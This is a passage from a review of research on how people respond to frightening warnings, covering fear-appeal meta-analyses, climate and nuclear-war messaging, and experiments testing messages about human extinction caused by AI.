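Some studies suggest that the reaction depends on which social norm people have in mind. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* pooled 64 results and found a small-to-medium effect of this kind, *g* = 0.34, where *g* is a version of *d* corrected for small samples. If the effect is real, a warning that dwells on international cooperation might make readers more cooperative, and one that dwells on an arms race might make them more competitive. But the estimate shrank after corrections for publication bias, which is journals' tendency to favor positive results.

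The theory's central claim was not supported in its largest test. *Many Labs 4*, by Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, reports how 21 American laboratories repeated a well-known 1994 experiment with more than 2,200 participants. About half of the laboratories designed their own procedure from the published article, and the others followed one that experts on the theory had helped to design. Neither group found that thinking about death made people defend their country more. The pooled difference was about 0.07 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

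The laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around Donald Trump's first election. Klein and colleagues report that one of the original researchers would not have run the study then, and they accept that the effect might appear only in certain political climates. But *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reports a series of experiments that also failed to find it.

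Another large project tested an earlier step, whether writing about death brings death to mind at all. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, collected data from 22 laboratories in 11 countries and analyzed results from about 3,400 students. Some of the students filled in incomplete words, six of which could become words about death. For example, "COFF_ _" could become "coffin" or "coffee". Those who had written about their own death produced an average of 0.17 more death-related words than those who had written about dental pain.

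The effect was real but small, and it was weaker after a delay. Terror management researchers had generally expected it to be stronger after a delay, because they thought that people suppress thoughts of death at first and show the effects later. Rife and colleagues suggest that a reminder may make people think about death without making them defend their culture. Their data come from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when both groups may already have been thinking about death.

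*Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025) reviewed at least 643 studies of terror management theory using several statistical methods, which often gave conflicting answers. It concluded that some studies had found real effects, but that most studies were too small and many results might be spurious. It advised researchers to expect a correlation of about 0.18 (*d* ≈ 0.37). Detecting an effect of that size 80% of the time would take about 115 people in each of two groups, but Rife and colleagues mention earlier studies with as few as 17 participants in total. The theory is therefore a weak basis for confident claims about how people react to AI warnings.

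### Resistance to being told what to do

In *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966), the psychologist Jack Brehm argued that people who feel someone is threatening their freedom try to restore it. They may do the forbidden thing, argue back or turn against the speaker. This can happen without fear, as when someone becomes reluctant to take the last biscuit because a polite stranger insists on it.

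Unlike a warning that only describes a danger, a demand to ban AI threatens the freedom of people who build it, enjoy using it or hope that it will cure a relative's illness. A proposed treaty to ban AI might therefore seem the most effective remedy to some readers and provoke the most resistance in others. Wording should matter as well, because "We must shut it all down" leaves less room for choice than "here is the evidence, judge for yourself", even if the danger is the same.

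The evidence is better for reactance than for terror management theory, though much of it comes from health messages. James Dillard and Lijiang Shen, in *On the Nature of Reactance and Its Role in Persuasive Health Communication* (2005), gave students messages about flossing and binge drinking and found that reactance consisted of anger mixed with counterarguments. Stephen Rains pooled 20 studies with nearly 5,000 participants in *The Nature of Psychological Reactance Revisited* (2013) and found that this description fitted the results better than the alternatives. These studies support the idea that people resist pressure, but they do not show that people resist a prediction merely because it is frightening.

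### Numbness to large death tolls

Witte's model implies that a greater perceived threat will produce a stronger response of some kind. The psychologist Paul Slovic doubts that people feel much difference between a very large disaster and an even larger one. *If I look at the mass I will never act* (Slovic, 2007) asks why decent people repeatedly ignore genocide. Slovic argues that attention and mental images produce the feelings that move people to help, and that statistics supply neither, a result he calls psychic numbing. He quotes the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who would have risked his life for one suffering man but said of nuclear war, "I am unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million."

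Part of Slovic's explanation comes from research on perception. People notice one extra candle in a dark room but not in a bright one, and their feelings about deaths may flatten in the same way. If feeling grew with the logarithm of the number of deaths, as Gustav Fechner proposed for sensations in the 19th century, a disaster that killed 1,000 people would score 3 and one that killed eight billion would score 9.9. The second would feel about 3.3 times as bad, although it killed eight million times as many people. On this view, changing "millions will die" to "everyone will die" would add little feeling, and a story about one child might move readers more than either.

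Slovic does not think that people ought to value lives this way. He mentions an argument that very large losses should count for more than their numbers suggest, because they threaten the survival of a whole community. Extinction is the extreme case. Unlike genocide in a distant country, it would also kill the reader. Someone who feels nothing about eight billion deaths may still feel strongly about their own daughter's.

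The best-known experiments in this area compare donations to one identified person with donations to a group or a statistic, and recent attempts to repeat them have failed. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated a 2005 experiment with 2,003 Americans and found no support for the claim that people give more to a single identified victim. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat a 2007 experiment that Slovic co-wrote, which also failed. These results weaken the advice to put one child's face on a campaign. They are less relevant to the separate claim that feelings level off as the death toll rises from millions to billions, which matters more for extinction warnings.

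### A limited stock of worry

Some critics of extinction warnings object that they distract people from harms that AI is already causing. The psychological version of this objection is the "finite pool of worry", which Elke Weber proposed in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. If people can only worry so much, starting to worry about extinction would make them worry less about deepfakes, jobs or the climate, and a war or a recession would make them worry less about AI.

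The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test whether a new worry displaces older ones, because it suddenly worried almost everyone. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British people in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, respondents considered climate change as serious as before. On the fourth, its seriousness for themselves and their families, the average fell by only 0.10 points on a five-point scale. Even during lockdown, 55% thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world's future than COVID-19, and 33% thought the opposite.

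Over roughly the same period, the share of British tweets that mentioned "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* also found fewer tweets about climate change when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher, and took this as support for the theory. But people can stop tweeting about something and still worry about it.

*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) measured attention and worry separately in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried about it more, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about climate change. Weber, who had proposed the finite pool of worry, co-wrote the paper. The surveys by Evensen and colleagues are weaker evidence on this point, because they asked how serious climate change was rather than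 how worried people felt, and because school strikes and wildfires in the same months may have kept concern high.

If AI is similar, the distraction objection is stronger when applied to newspaper space and parliamentary time than to what people worry about. A front-page story about extinction leaves less room for one about biased hiring software, but its readers may still become more worried about both.

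### Where the theories conflict

Several of these theories can explain the same reaction after the fact. If the nurse reads the warning, snorts and closes the page, Witte could say she was protecting herself from fear, Brehm could say she disliked being lectured, and Slovic could say eight billion deaths meant nothing to her. Researchers would have to change one part of the warning at a time to tell these explanations apart.

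| Change or measurement | Prediction | Rival prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Add a remedy that readers believe in | Witte's model: less denial and more action | Terror management: little change, since readers still think about death |
| Replace "you must" with "you can decide" | Reactance: less anger | Witte's model: no change, unless efficacy changes too |
| Raise the toll from one million to everyone | Witte's model: a stronger response, if readers feel more threatened | Psychic numbing: almost the same feeling |
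| Ask about patriotism or religion afterwards | Terror management: stronger commitment | Witte's model: no particular change |
| Ask about climate change afterwards | Limited worry: less worry | Limited attention: the same worry, but less interest in reading about it |

Witte and Brehm also disagree about reactance. Witte treats it as a by-product of fear in people who see no way out, so a believable remedy should reduce it. Brehm treats it as a response to pressure, so a remedy that involves a ban could make it worse. An experiment could show who is right about AI warnings by varying the remedy and the forcefulness of the wording independently.

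Researchers cannot assume from these theories that everyone who rejects a warning is being defensive. The nurse may have considered the argument and found it unconvincing, as many AI researchers have. Researchers could check by comparing her reaction to the warning with and without a remedy. A treaty proposal is not evidence that superintelligence is dangerous, so adding one should not persuade readers who reject the warning on its merits, but it should make the warning more believable to readers who are protecting themselves from fear, because it shows them a way out. Researchers would also need to ask how frightened people felt while reading. If Witte is right, many of those who dismiss the warning when it has no remedy will have been among the most frightened. Those who dismissed it but stayed calm throughout probably just disagreed.

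## Experiments with frightening messages about health, climate and nuclear war

In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach reported an experiment in which American high-school students heard one of three lectures about tooth decay. A net 36% of students who heard the mildest lecture moved closer to the recommended dental care, compared with a net 8% of those who heard the most frightening one, which included pictures of diseased gums. The result became classic evidence that fear backfires, but later experiments on health mostly suggest the opposite. Studies of climate change and nuclear war, which no individual can prevent alone, are less encouraging for people who write extinction warnings.

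### The average effect of a frightening health message

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) was the largest review of this research when it appeared, a meta-analysis of 127 articles with 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. Each experiment compared a group that received a frightening message with a group that received a milder message, a neutral one or none. The frightening messages moved people towards the recommended attitude or action by an average of *d* = 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35).

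For this average, Tannenbaum and colleagues combined whichever attitudes, intentions and behaviour each experiment had measured into a single score. Most of the samples consisted of students. In about 80% of the samples, researchers measured the effect on the day people saw the message. The effect was no smaller in the 27 samples with a delay of more than two weeks, so it does not seem to fade quickly, though those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways.

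Janis and Feshbach's result did not hold up as a general rule. In 21 samples that included at least three levels of fear, the most frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones (*d* = −0.05). Tannenbaum and colleagues inferred that fear helps up to a point, after which more fear adds nothing. But the confidence interval runs from −0.34 to 0.24, so the most frightening messages could be modestly more or less effective than moderate ones, and the result gives campaigners little help in choosing between a sober warning and a lurid one.

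Messages had a larger average effect when they presented a danger as both serious and personal (*d* = 0.39) than when they stressed only its seriousness (*d* = 0.23). One message about breast cancer, for example, followed a statistic with the words "You also run that risk!" Messages that stressed only seriousness changed attitudes and intentions but may have had no effect on behaviour. An extinction warning applies to every reader, but a phrase like "the future of humanity" may not make anyone think of their own death.

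### Fear with and without a remedy

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (*Threatening communication*, 2013) had reached a much less favourable conclusion from far fewer studies. They included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour rather than thoughts or intentions, and six studies qualified. In these, a more threatening message changed behaviour when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31) but not when it was low, as Witte's model predicts.

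Writing on the website Sciencer (2016), Peters blamed the long controversy on earlier reviews that were not strict enough in choosing studies. Suppose researchers show some smokers a frightening film that ends with a helpline number, and show other smokers nothing. If more of the first group quit, the reason could be the film or the helpline. To find out which, the researchers need four groups, which see the film with the number, the film alone, the number alone or neither.

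Experiments that varied efficacy in this way have had mixed results. Norman Wong and Joseph Cappella tested antismoking messages on 555 smokers in 2009. Tannenbaum and colleagues calculated that the more frightening messages had no effect on intentions to quit when they offered little reassurance about quitting (*d* = −0.01) and a large effect when they offered a lot (*d* = 0.81). But in a 1987 experiment by Sandy Wurtele and James Maddux, messages urging women to exercise had their largest effect (*d* = 1.42) in the group that received no reassurance, though each comparison involved only 40 people. Peters and his co-authors would count neither result, because both concern intentions.

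Across all the studies they collected, Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of 0.43 for messages with a statement about efficacy and 0.21 for messages without one. Because 0.21 is clearly above zero, they rejected the idea that fear is useless or harmful without such a statement. They also reported finding no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire.

That argument has a gap, because a message may not mention efficacy and still reach people who have plenty of it. Someone who reads a frightening leaflet about tetanus probably knows where to find a doctor. The figure of 0.21 therefore does not show that fear moves people who feel helpless. The opposing case rests on only six studies, so a handful of new ones could change the result.

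The dispute resumed when Kok, Peters and colleagues (2018) argued in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* that fear changes behaviour only under "specific, rare circumstances". Malouff (2018) disagreed in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, but fairly summarised their argument that no convincing experiment shows fear changing health behaviour in people with low self-efficacy, and that smokers have low self-efficacy for quitting. Dolores Albarracín, who had co-written the larger meta-analysis, and Benjamin White replied that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments. Health organisations are also divided. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (2021), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

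Both camps accept that fear works better when people believe in the remedy. They disagree about how fear affects people who see no remedy, a group that probably includes many readers of an extinction warning.

Evidence about behaviour is scarce even in health. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions towards vaccination and made people more likely to seek and share information. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated. In that experiment, Ryoko Sato and Yoshito Takasaki showed women in Nigeria a flipchart about tetanus with or without frightening material, and the two groups got vaccinated at about the same rate.

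*The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey and colleagues, 2013) pooled 13 studies with 3,044 participants and found that threatening road safety messages frightened people a great deal but did not detectably change how they drove. One explanation discussed in the paper is that fear works mainly as feedback on people's own decisions. A driver who overtakes on a bend and gets a fright may resolve never to do it again. Someone who watches a film about another person's crash has no such decision to regret. The same is true of someone who reads a warning about superintelligence.

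### Gloomy messages about climate change

Climate change is a closer comparison for AI because people cannot prevent it individually and depend on experts to explain the danger. *"Fear Won't Do It"* (2009), by Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole, draws on two British studies of how people respond to images and symbols of climate change. Dramatic images caught people's attention and made the subject seem important, but they also tended to make it seem remote or leave people feeling powerless. Images connected with everyday life made people feel more able to act. The studies recorded what participants said about the pictures, so they are better evidence about feelings than about later behaviour.

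Feinberg and Willer suggested in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011) that frightening messages can also make people doubt the danger. Many people like to believe that the world is just and that people get roughly what they deserve. A forecast that climate change will ruin the lives of innocent children contradicts that belief, and people can keep the belief by rejecting the forecast.

Their first experiment involved 97 undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley. The students first answered questions about their politics, their scepticism about global warming and how just they thought the world was, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*. They then read a news article that ended with either apocalyptic consequences or possible technological solutions. Students who believed strongly in a just world became more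 sceptical after the dire article, and scepticism fell after the hopeful one.

The dire article was gloomier than the other and also offered no solution. The students who read it may have been protecting their belief in justice, or they may have been reacting to a threat without a remedy, as in Witte's model.

The second experiment tried to test the role of belief in a just world. According to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, 45 online participants in 15 American cities unscrambled sentences. Half were given sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the rest were given sentences that implied the opposite. All of them watched alarming videos about global warming. Those given the just-world sentences became more sceptical and less willing to reduce their own emissions. But with about 22 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance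 of detecting an effect only if *d* was about 0.85 or more, roughly three times the average effect of a frightening health message. Small experiments also often overestimate the effects they find.

A far larger experiment, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 messages or exercises, or to a control group that read a passage from Charles Dickens's *Great Expectations*. Each group had about 5,000 people. One deliberately gloomy message told readers that if they worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas, they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". The wording closely follows the opening of David Wallace-Wells's 2017 article *The Uninhabitable Earth*. Participants rated their emotions before and after reading the message.

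Everyone then answered questions about their climate beliefs and their support for nine policies, and said whether they would post a fact about meat, dairy and carbon emissions on social media. Finally, they could do a dull task to get trees planted. Each page showed 60 numbers, and participants had to pick out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid to plant one tree for each page a participant completed, up to eight per person, for a total of 333,333 trees.

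The gloomy message increased willingness to share the post by 12.1%, more than any of the other ten. It also led people to plant fewer trees than the control group did. On average, it did not reduce belief in climate change or support for policies, which is evidence against the idea that dire messages generally cause denial.

The gloomy message affected believers and doubters differently. Among people whose belief in climate change was below about 65 on a 100-point scale, it reduced support for climate policies, although it still made sceptics more willing to share the post. Vlasceanu and colleagues had not asked participants about their beliefs beforehand, so they estimated each person's initial belief from the answers given afterwards, which makes this finding less secure than the main results. If it is right, it matters for AI, because participants' average belief in climate change was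 85.7 out of 100, and a warning about extinction by AI will probably reach many more doubters.

People may have planted fewer trees after reading about catastrophe because a few trees seemed pointless against such a large problem. They may also have run out of patience, since the messages and exercises that reduced tree planting were the ones that took longest. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five of the 11 messages and exercises increased tree planting, but the gloomy message did not. Or people who had promised to share a post may have felt they had done their part. Those willing to share also planted more trees, which seems to count against this explanation, but people who were keen to help would do more of both anyway.

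The experiment does not decide between these explanations. Whichever is right, campaigners should not judge a warning by how often people share it.

Other approaches did a little better at raising support for policy. Writing a letter for a child to read in the future produced the largest average gain, 2.6 points on the 100-point scale. In a linked study, academics predicted the effects on tree planting in the United States no better than a simple rule that assumed no effect.

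Environmental agencies often give people feedback on their personal carbon footprints, but *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025), which compared many strategies in a single experiment, found that this feedback did not change behaviour.

### Americans after *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC showed *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri and the slow deaths of people who survive it. The film reached more people in one evening than any experiment could. Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*, puts the audience at about 100 million, or 62% of the households watching television at the time.

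Many people expected the film *The Day After* to turn Americans against the arms race. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports random nationwide telephone surveys conducted on the evening of the broadcast, before the film began and after it ended. Attitudes changed much less than expected. The surveys were only a few hours apart, so other news could hardly have hidden a change. But viewers had little time to think before they answered, and weeks of publicity had made many people think about nuclear war before the first survey.

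For *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the film *The Day After* was broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards. They asked how salient nuclear war was and whether people thought their own political actions could help prevent it. They disputed the impression, given by many polls, that the film had made no difference. A viewer can start to think about nuclear war every day without changing their mind about missiles, and a poll about defence policy would miss that. The study's weakness is that people chose whether to watch, so viewers may have differed from non-viewers in ways that also affected how their views changed.

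Powell's University of Chicago master's thesis examined longer trends and found that Americans' sense that nuclear war was imminent had peaked in 1982 and was already falling when the film appeared. The film and the scientific debate about nuclear winter, which began in the same months, did not reverse the decline. Public fear evidently does not have to rise with media attention.

The film's effect was small, possibly because it told Americans little they did not already believe. They had lived with nuclear weapons for nearly 40 years, and most presumably thought nuclear war would be terrible. They disagreed about how to prevent it, and scenes of a burning city do not show whether a larger arsenal makes war more or less likely.

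President Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After* before the public did and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Mental Floss' *When The Day After Terrorized 100 Million Viewers* quotes the rest of the entry, in which he concluded that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to make sure there was never a nuclear war. Supporters of a nuclear freeze could have watched the same scenes and concluded that the deterrent was the danger.

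Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, nevertheless argues that the events of autumn 1983, including the film, led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy" towards the Soviet Union. Those events also included the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner and a NATO exercise that alarmed Moscow, so nobody can isolate the film's effect. The claim still deserves attention because a warning that barely affects the average viewer could matter a great deal if it influences a president, and opinion surveys would not detect that influence.

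### What carries over to AI

Extinction warnings differ from the messages in this research in ways that affect how people are likely to respond.

| | Health messages | Climate messages | *The Day After* | Extinction warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the harm happened before? | Yes, often to people the reader knows | In part | In two cities, but never on this scale | No |
| Do experts agree on the danger? | Usually | Yes, on its cause | On what a bomb does, less on the odds of war | No |
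| Can readers protect themselves? | Usually | Hardly | Hardly | No |
| What do readers have to do? | Quit, have a test, get vaccinated | Use less energy, support policies | Nothing specific | Sign a petition, write to a legislator, support a halt |

A prediction of an extinction warning's effect from these experiments alone could start with the 13 samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' review that concerned the environment or society. Their average effect was *d* = 0.24, with a confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.45. If support for a pause in AI development were measured on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20, that would be a rise of about 5 points, with a range of half a point to 9 points. This is a guess about questionnaire answers. The vaccination and tree-planting results suggest that the effect on behaviour would be closer to zero.

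A warning is not necessarily weaker because the danger is new to its audience. In 1974 Reginald Smart and Dianne Fejer gave people frightening messages about marijuana and about a drug that did not exist. The marijuana messages had little or no effect on the intentions of users (*d* = −0.17) or non-users (*d* = −0.05), but the message about the fictional drug had a very large effect (*d* = 1.66). People who know nothing about a danger have no experience or settled opinion to weigh against a warning. On this evidence, an extinction warning might have the most influence on people who have never thought about AI risk, and much less on those who use a chatbot every day and like it.

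But people can avoid an unknown drug without giving anything up, and Smart and Fejer's participants did not hear a rival expert call the drug harmless. People who hear that AI will kill everyone will soon also hear scientists call this nonsense. Experiments on health usually present one message from one apparently reliable source, then ask participants for their reaction before anyone can dispute the message. Their results are therefore more likely to overstate than understate the effect of a contested warning outside the laboratory.

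People who write extinction warnings have no personal remedy to offer, so they have to rely on readers' willingness to act for a shared goal. Fear appeals worked better when they asked for a single act (*d* = 0.43) than when they asked people to keep something up (*d* = 0.21), which suggests that asking readers to sign a petition might work better than asking for a long commitment to activism. The comparison is between different experiments, though, so the single acts may have been easier for other reasons.

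The second result comes from the 63-country experiment, in which one group read about large problems that people had solved together, including the repair of the ozone layer after a 1987 agreement. Without relying on fear, this increased support for climate policies among people who were at least moderately convinced that climate change was real. Campaigners for a treaty on superintelligence could use the same example. Readers who know the history might object that the cases differ, because chemical companies were already developing substitutes for the gases that damaged the ozone layer and AI companies have no substitute for superintelligence to sell.

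## Experiments with messages about extinction by AI

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested what they call the distraction hypothesis, the objection that extinction warnings distract people from present harms such as biased software, misinformation and deepfake pornography. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Most other tests of extinction warnings are much smaller, and several have no control group.

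### Extinction headlines and present harms

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Some participants read five headlines and opening texts about existential risks from AI, some read five about its immediate dangers, and some read five about its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite all the headlines from real ones in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

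Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause various harms or be capable of causing them. Reading about existential risks raised the average rating for those risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment (3,000 Americans, February 2024) and by 0.25 points in the third (4,800 Americans, June). If individual answers had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the 0.25-point rise would be *d* ≈ 0.21, close to the average for fear appeals about the environment and society. On a ten-point scale, the rise in June was 0.31 points, about half as large relative to the length of the scale.

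Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data. With that many tests, chance alone would produce three or four "significant" results at the usual 5% threshold, so they corrected for the number of tests. The two results on the five-point scale remained significant after the correction, but the one on the ten-point scale did not.

The distraction hypothesis predicts that people who read about extinction will rate present harms lower than the control group does. The table shows the differences between the two groups. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect.

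| Question about present harms | Experiment | Difference | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause them? (1–5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Can AI cause them? (1–5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Can AI cause them? (1–10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely are they within ten years? (1–10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely are they within ten years? (1–10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
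| How significant would the impact be? (1–10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How significant would the impact be? (1–10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven differences are positive, so the extinction headlines made people rate present harms slightly higher, if anything. The exception is a drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, run in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, which narrowly missed significance at the 5% level after correction. The drop did not recur in June, and working back from that experiment's uncorrected p-value gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to 0.40, which is hard to reconcile with the May result. The experiments differed in that people rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of outcome in May and all of the statements in June. But even if both estimates deserve equal weight, they average to a drop of about 0.15 points on a ten-point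 scale.

This is consistent with the pandemic surveys on worry about the climate. But ratings cannot measure competition for attention, because a participant can rate both extinction and biased software eight out of ten. Hoes and Gilardi asked people in the first two experiments to rank outcomes, which forces a choice, but they left the ranking out of the third and based their conclusion on the ratings.

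Participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, even after reading about extinction. More surprisingly, they rated the two about equally on how significant the impact would be if it happened. Slovic's psychic numbing could explain this, since extinction may not feel much worse than a smaller disaster. The rating scale could also explain it, because someone who rates misinformation nine out of ten can rate extinction only one point higher.

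### Fearful and hopeful articles

For her master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger tested whether the tone of a warning matters by randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. Each article explained that AI was advancing rapidly and could cause a catastrophe if someone misused it or it escaped human control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one stressed promising work to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

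The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of people who read the fearful article rated the existential risk from AI a 7, compared with 2% of the control group. Only a third as many rated it a 1 as in the control group.

The fearful article had a less clear advantage on Roniger's policy questions. It did the most to increase support for a six-month pause in some AI development, and support for the pause was higher among readers who felt afraid and lower among those who felt hopeful. But all three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support for the agency was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the differences between the three articles could easily be due to chance.

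Readers found the fearful article less credible than the others. Those who read the hopeful one were more likely to think that regulation would work, which seems to have made up for its smaller effect on fear. This is what one would expect from Witte's model and from Bigsby and Albarracín's meta-analysis. Readers who believe safety work is already going well have good reason to support regulating AI, but less reason to support pausing it.

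These explanations are less secure than the comparison between the articles, because Roniger randomly assigned the articles but not the feelings. People who felt afraid while reading may already have been more worried about AI, and would then have supported a pause whatever they read. She also used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the texts could have produced the results. With about 300 people per group, she had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* = 0.23, and could easily have missed a smaller one. She warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

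An article about AI's risks can increase support for regulation without mentioning extinction. In May 2024 researchers gave about 3,000 Americans a mock news article about the risks of AI, a similar one about its benefits, or only a one-sentence definition. The article on risks was about 400 words long and covered subjects such as jobs, health care and education. Its readers expected AI's effects on these areas to be worse by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, and rated federal regulation 0.21 points more important. They also became less confident that science solves more problems than it creates, by 0.22 points, which would be a problem for campaigners who rely on the authority of scientists.

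A one-sentence warning has less effect. In 2021, Bingaman and colleagues told some participants that AI brought many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Of these participants, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who did not read the warning.

### Estimates before and after a warning

A simpler method is to ask people how likely extinction is, show them a warning and ask again. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to make the public aware of threats to human survival, did this with 500 American and Dutch adults in December 2022. Each person read or watched one of ten news items. On average, they put the probability of AI causing human extinction within a century at 13.5% beforehand and 20.3% afterwards. Videos raised the estimates by 4.8 percentage points more than articles did.

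In April 2023 the organisation repeated the test with 350 Americans and seven newer items, including Yudkowsky's article in *Time*. It also asked people to rate their concern from 0 to 10. Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* reports the results.

| Item | Rise in average estimate of extinction (percentage points) | Rise in average concern (points out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| *Time*, Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 |
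| CNN, interview with Stuart Russell | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, interview with Gary Marcus | 9 | 1.3 |
| *The Economist* | about 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News video | about 8 | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | about 4 | 0.9 |
| *Time*, Barten and Yampolskiy | about 4 | 1.3 |

Yudkowsky's article raised readers' estimates of the likelihood of extinction the most, but it raised their concern no more than the other *Time* article, which moved the estimates by only about 4 points.

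Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* reports the same participants' answers to questions about a pause. The share who wanted AI laboratories to stop training systems more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months rose from 24% to 39%. The share who wanted the government to impose a pause if the laboratories did not act quickly rose from 22% to 35%. Support afterwards was highest among people who had watched the CNN and CNBC items, whose titles both called for a pause. Yudkowsky's article and the CNN item most increased people's stated likelihood of voting in a referendum on a pause, by 1.5 points out of 10. Someone who opposed a pause could also have answered that they were "certain" to vote.

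The organisation suggested that trusted outlets have more effect, since more than 80% of participants expressed some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time*, compared with about 58% for Fox News. But the items also differed in content, because the Fox News video showed the White House responding to concerns about AI rather than a scientist making the case for them. Only 50 people saw each item, so the difference between *The Economist*, which raised awareness in 52% of its audience, and Yudkowsky's article, with 48%, is two people.

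The main weakness of both tests is the lack of a control group. People who give a probability, read a warning and immediately answer the same question again can guess what the researchers hope to see. The organisation's measure of "awareness" also counted everyone who ranked AI higher as a cause of extinction after the warning, or mentioned it for the first time, but did not subtract those who moved the other way. Even random changes of mind would therefore register as increased awareness.

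AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports an informal poll of about 570 Americans, run in four rounds. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of 11 short arguments, and then estimated it again. In the main round, with 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Counting only the increases would suggest that the arguments persuaded a fifth of readers, but it would leave out those who lowered their estimates.

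One of the 11 arguments was a decoy. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it only argued that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Readers found it more compelling than most of the real arguments, and it ranked above two of them in its effect on probability estimates. Some of the changes in the other groups must therefore be due to answering twice, or to being told that an argument for danger was coming. People also changed their estimates more often, both up and down, when they used a slider, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice.

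In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. When it removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose on average. Forty people are too few to measure the size of this effect, but the result is troubling for campaigners because most warnings outside an experiment meet with a rebuttal.

Among the real arguments, the one from expert opinion did worst, surprisingly, since campaigners use it often. A reader of the poll plausibly suggested that the argument reassured many participants because it mentioned experts who gave extinction a 5% chance, while participants' initial estimates had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%. If that is right, campaigners who quote the median from a survey of AI researchers may calm the people who already take the risk most seriously.

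In a pilot study reported in *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson showed each of 100 Americans one of four short texts and asked whether it had changed their minds. After about three minutes, 79% said they had become more concerned about catastrophic risks and 81% more supportive of federal regulation. A story about gradually losing control of AI scored highest, and an argument from expert opinion came second for concern, but with 25 people per text, the differences could easily be due to chance.

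Wilson's participants reported changing their minds far more often than AI Impacts' participants changed their numerical answers. The two studies used different texts, questions and methods. Wilson had no earlier answers to compare with, and he offered participants three options for becoming more concerned but only one for becoming less concerned. A fifth of his participants were friends and relatives who had volunteered for a trial run. His study is reasonable evidence that people found the texts persuasive, but it is poor evidence of how much their views changed.

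### Dates, victims and human language

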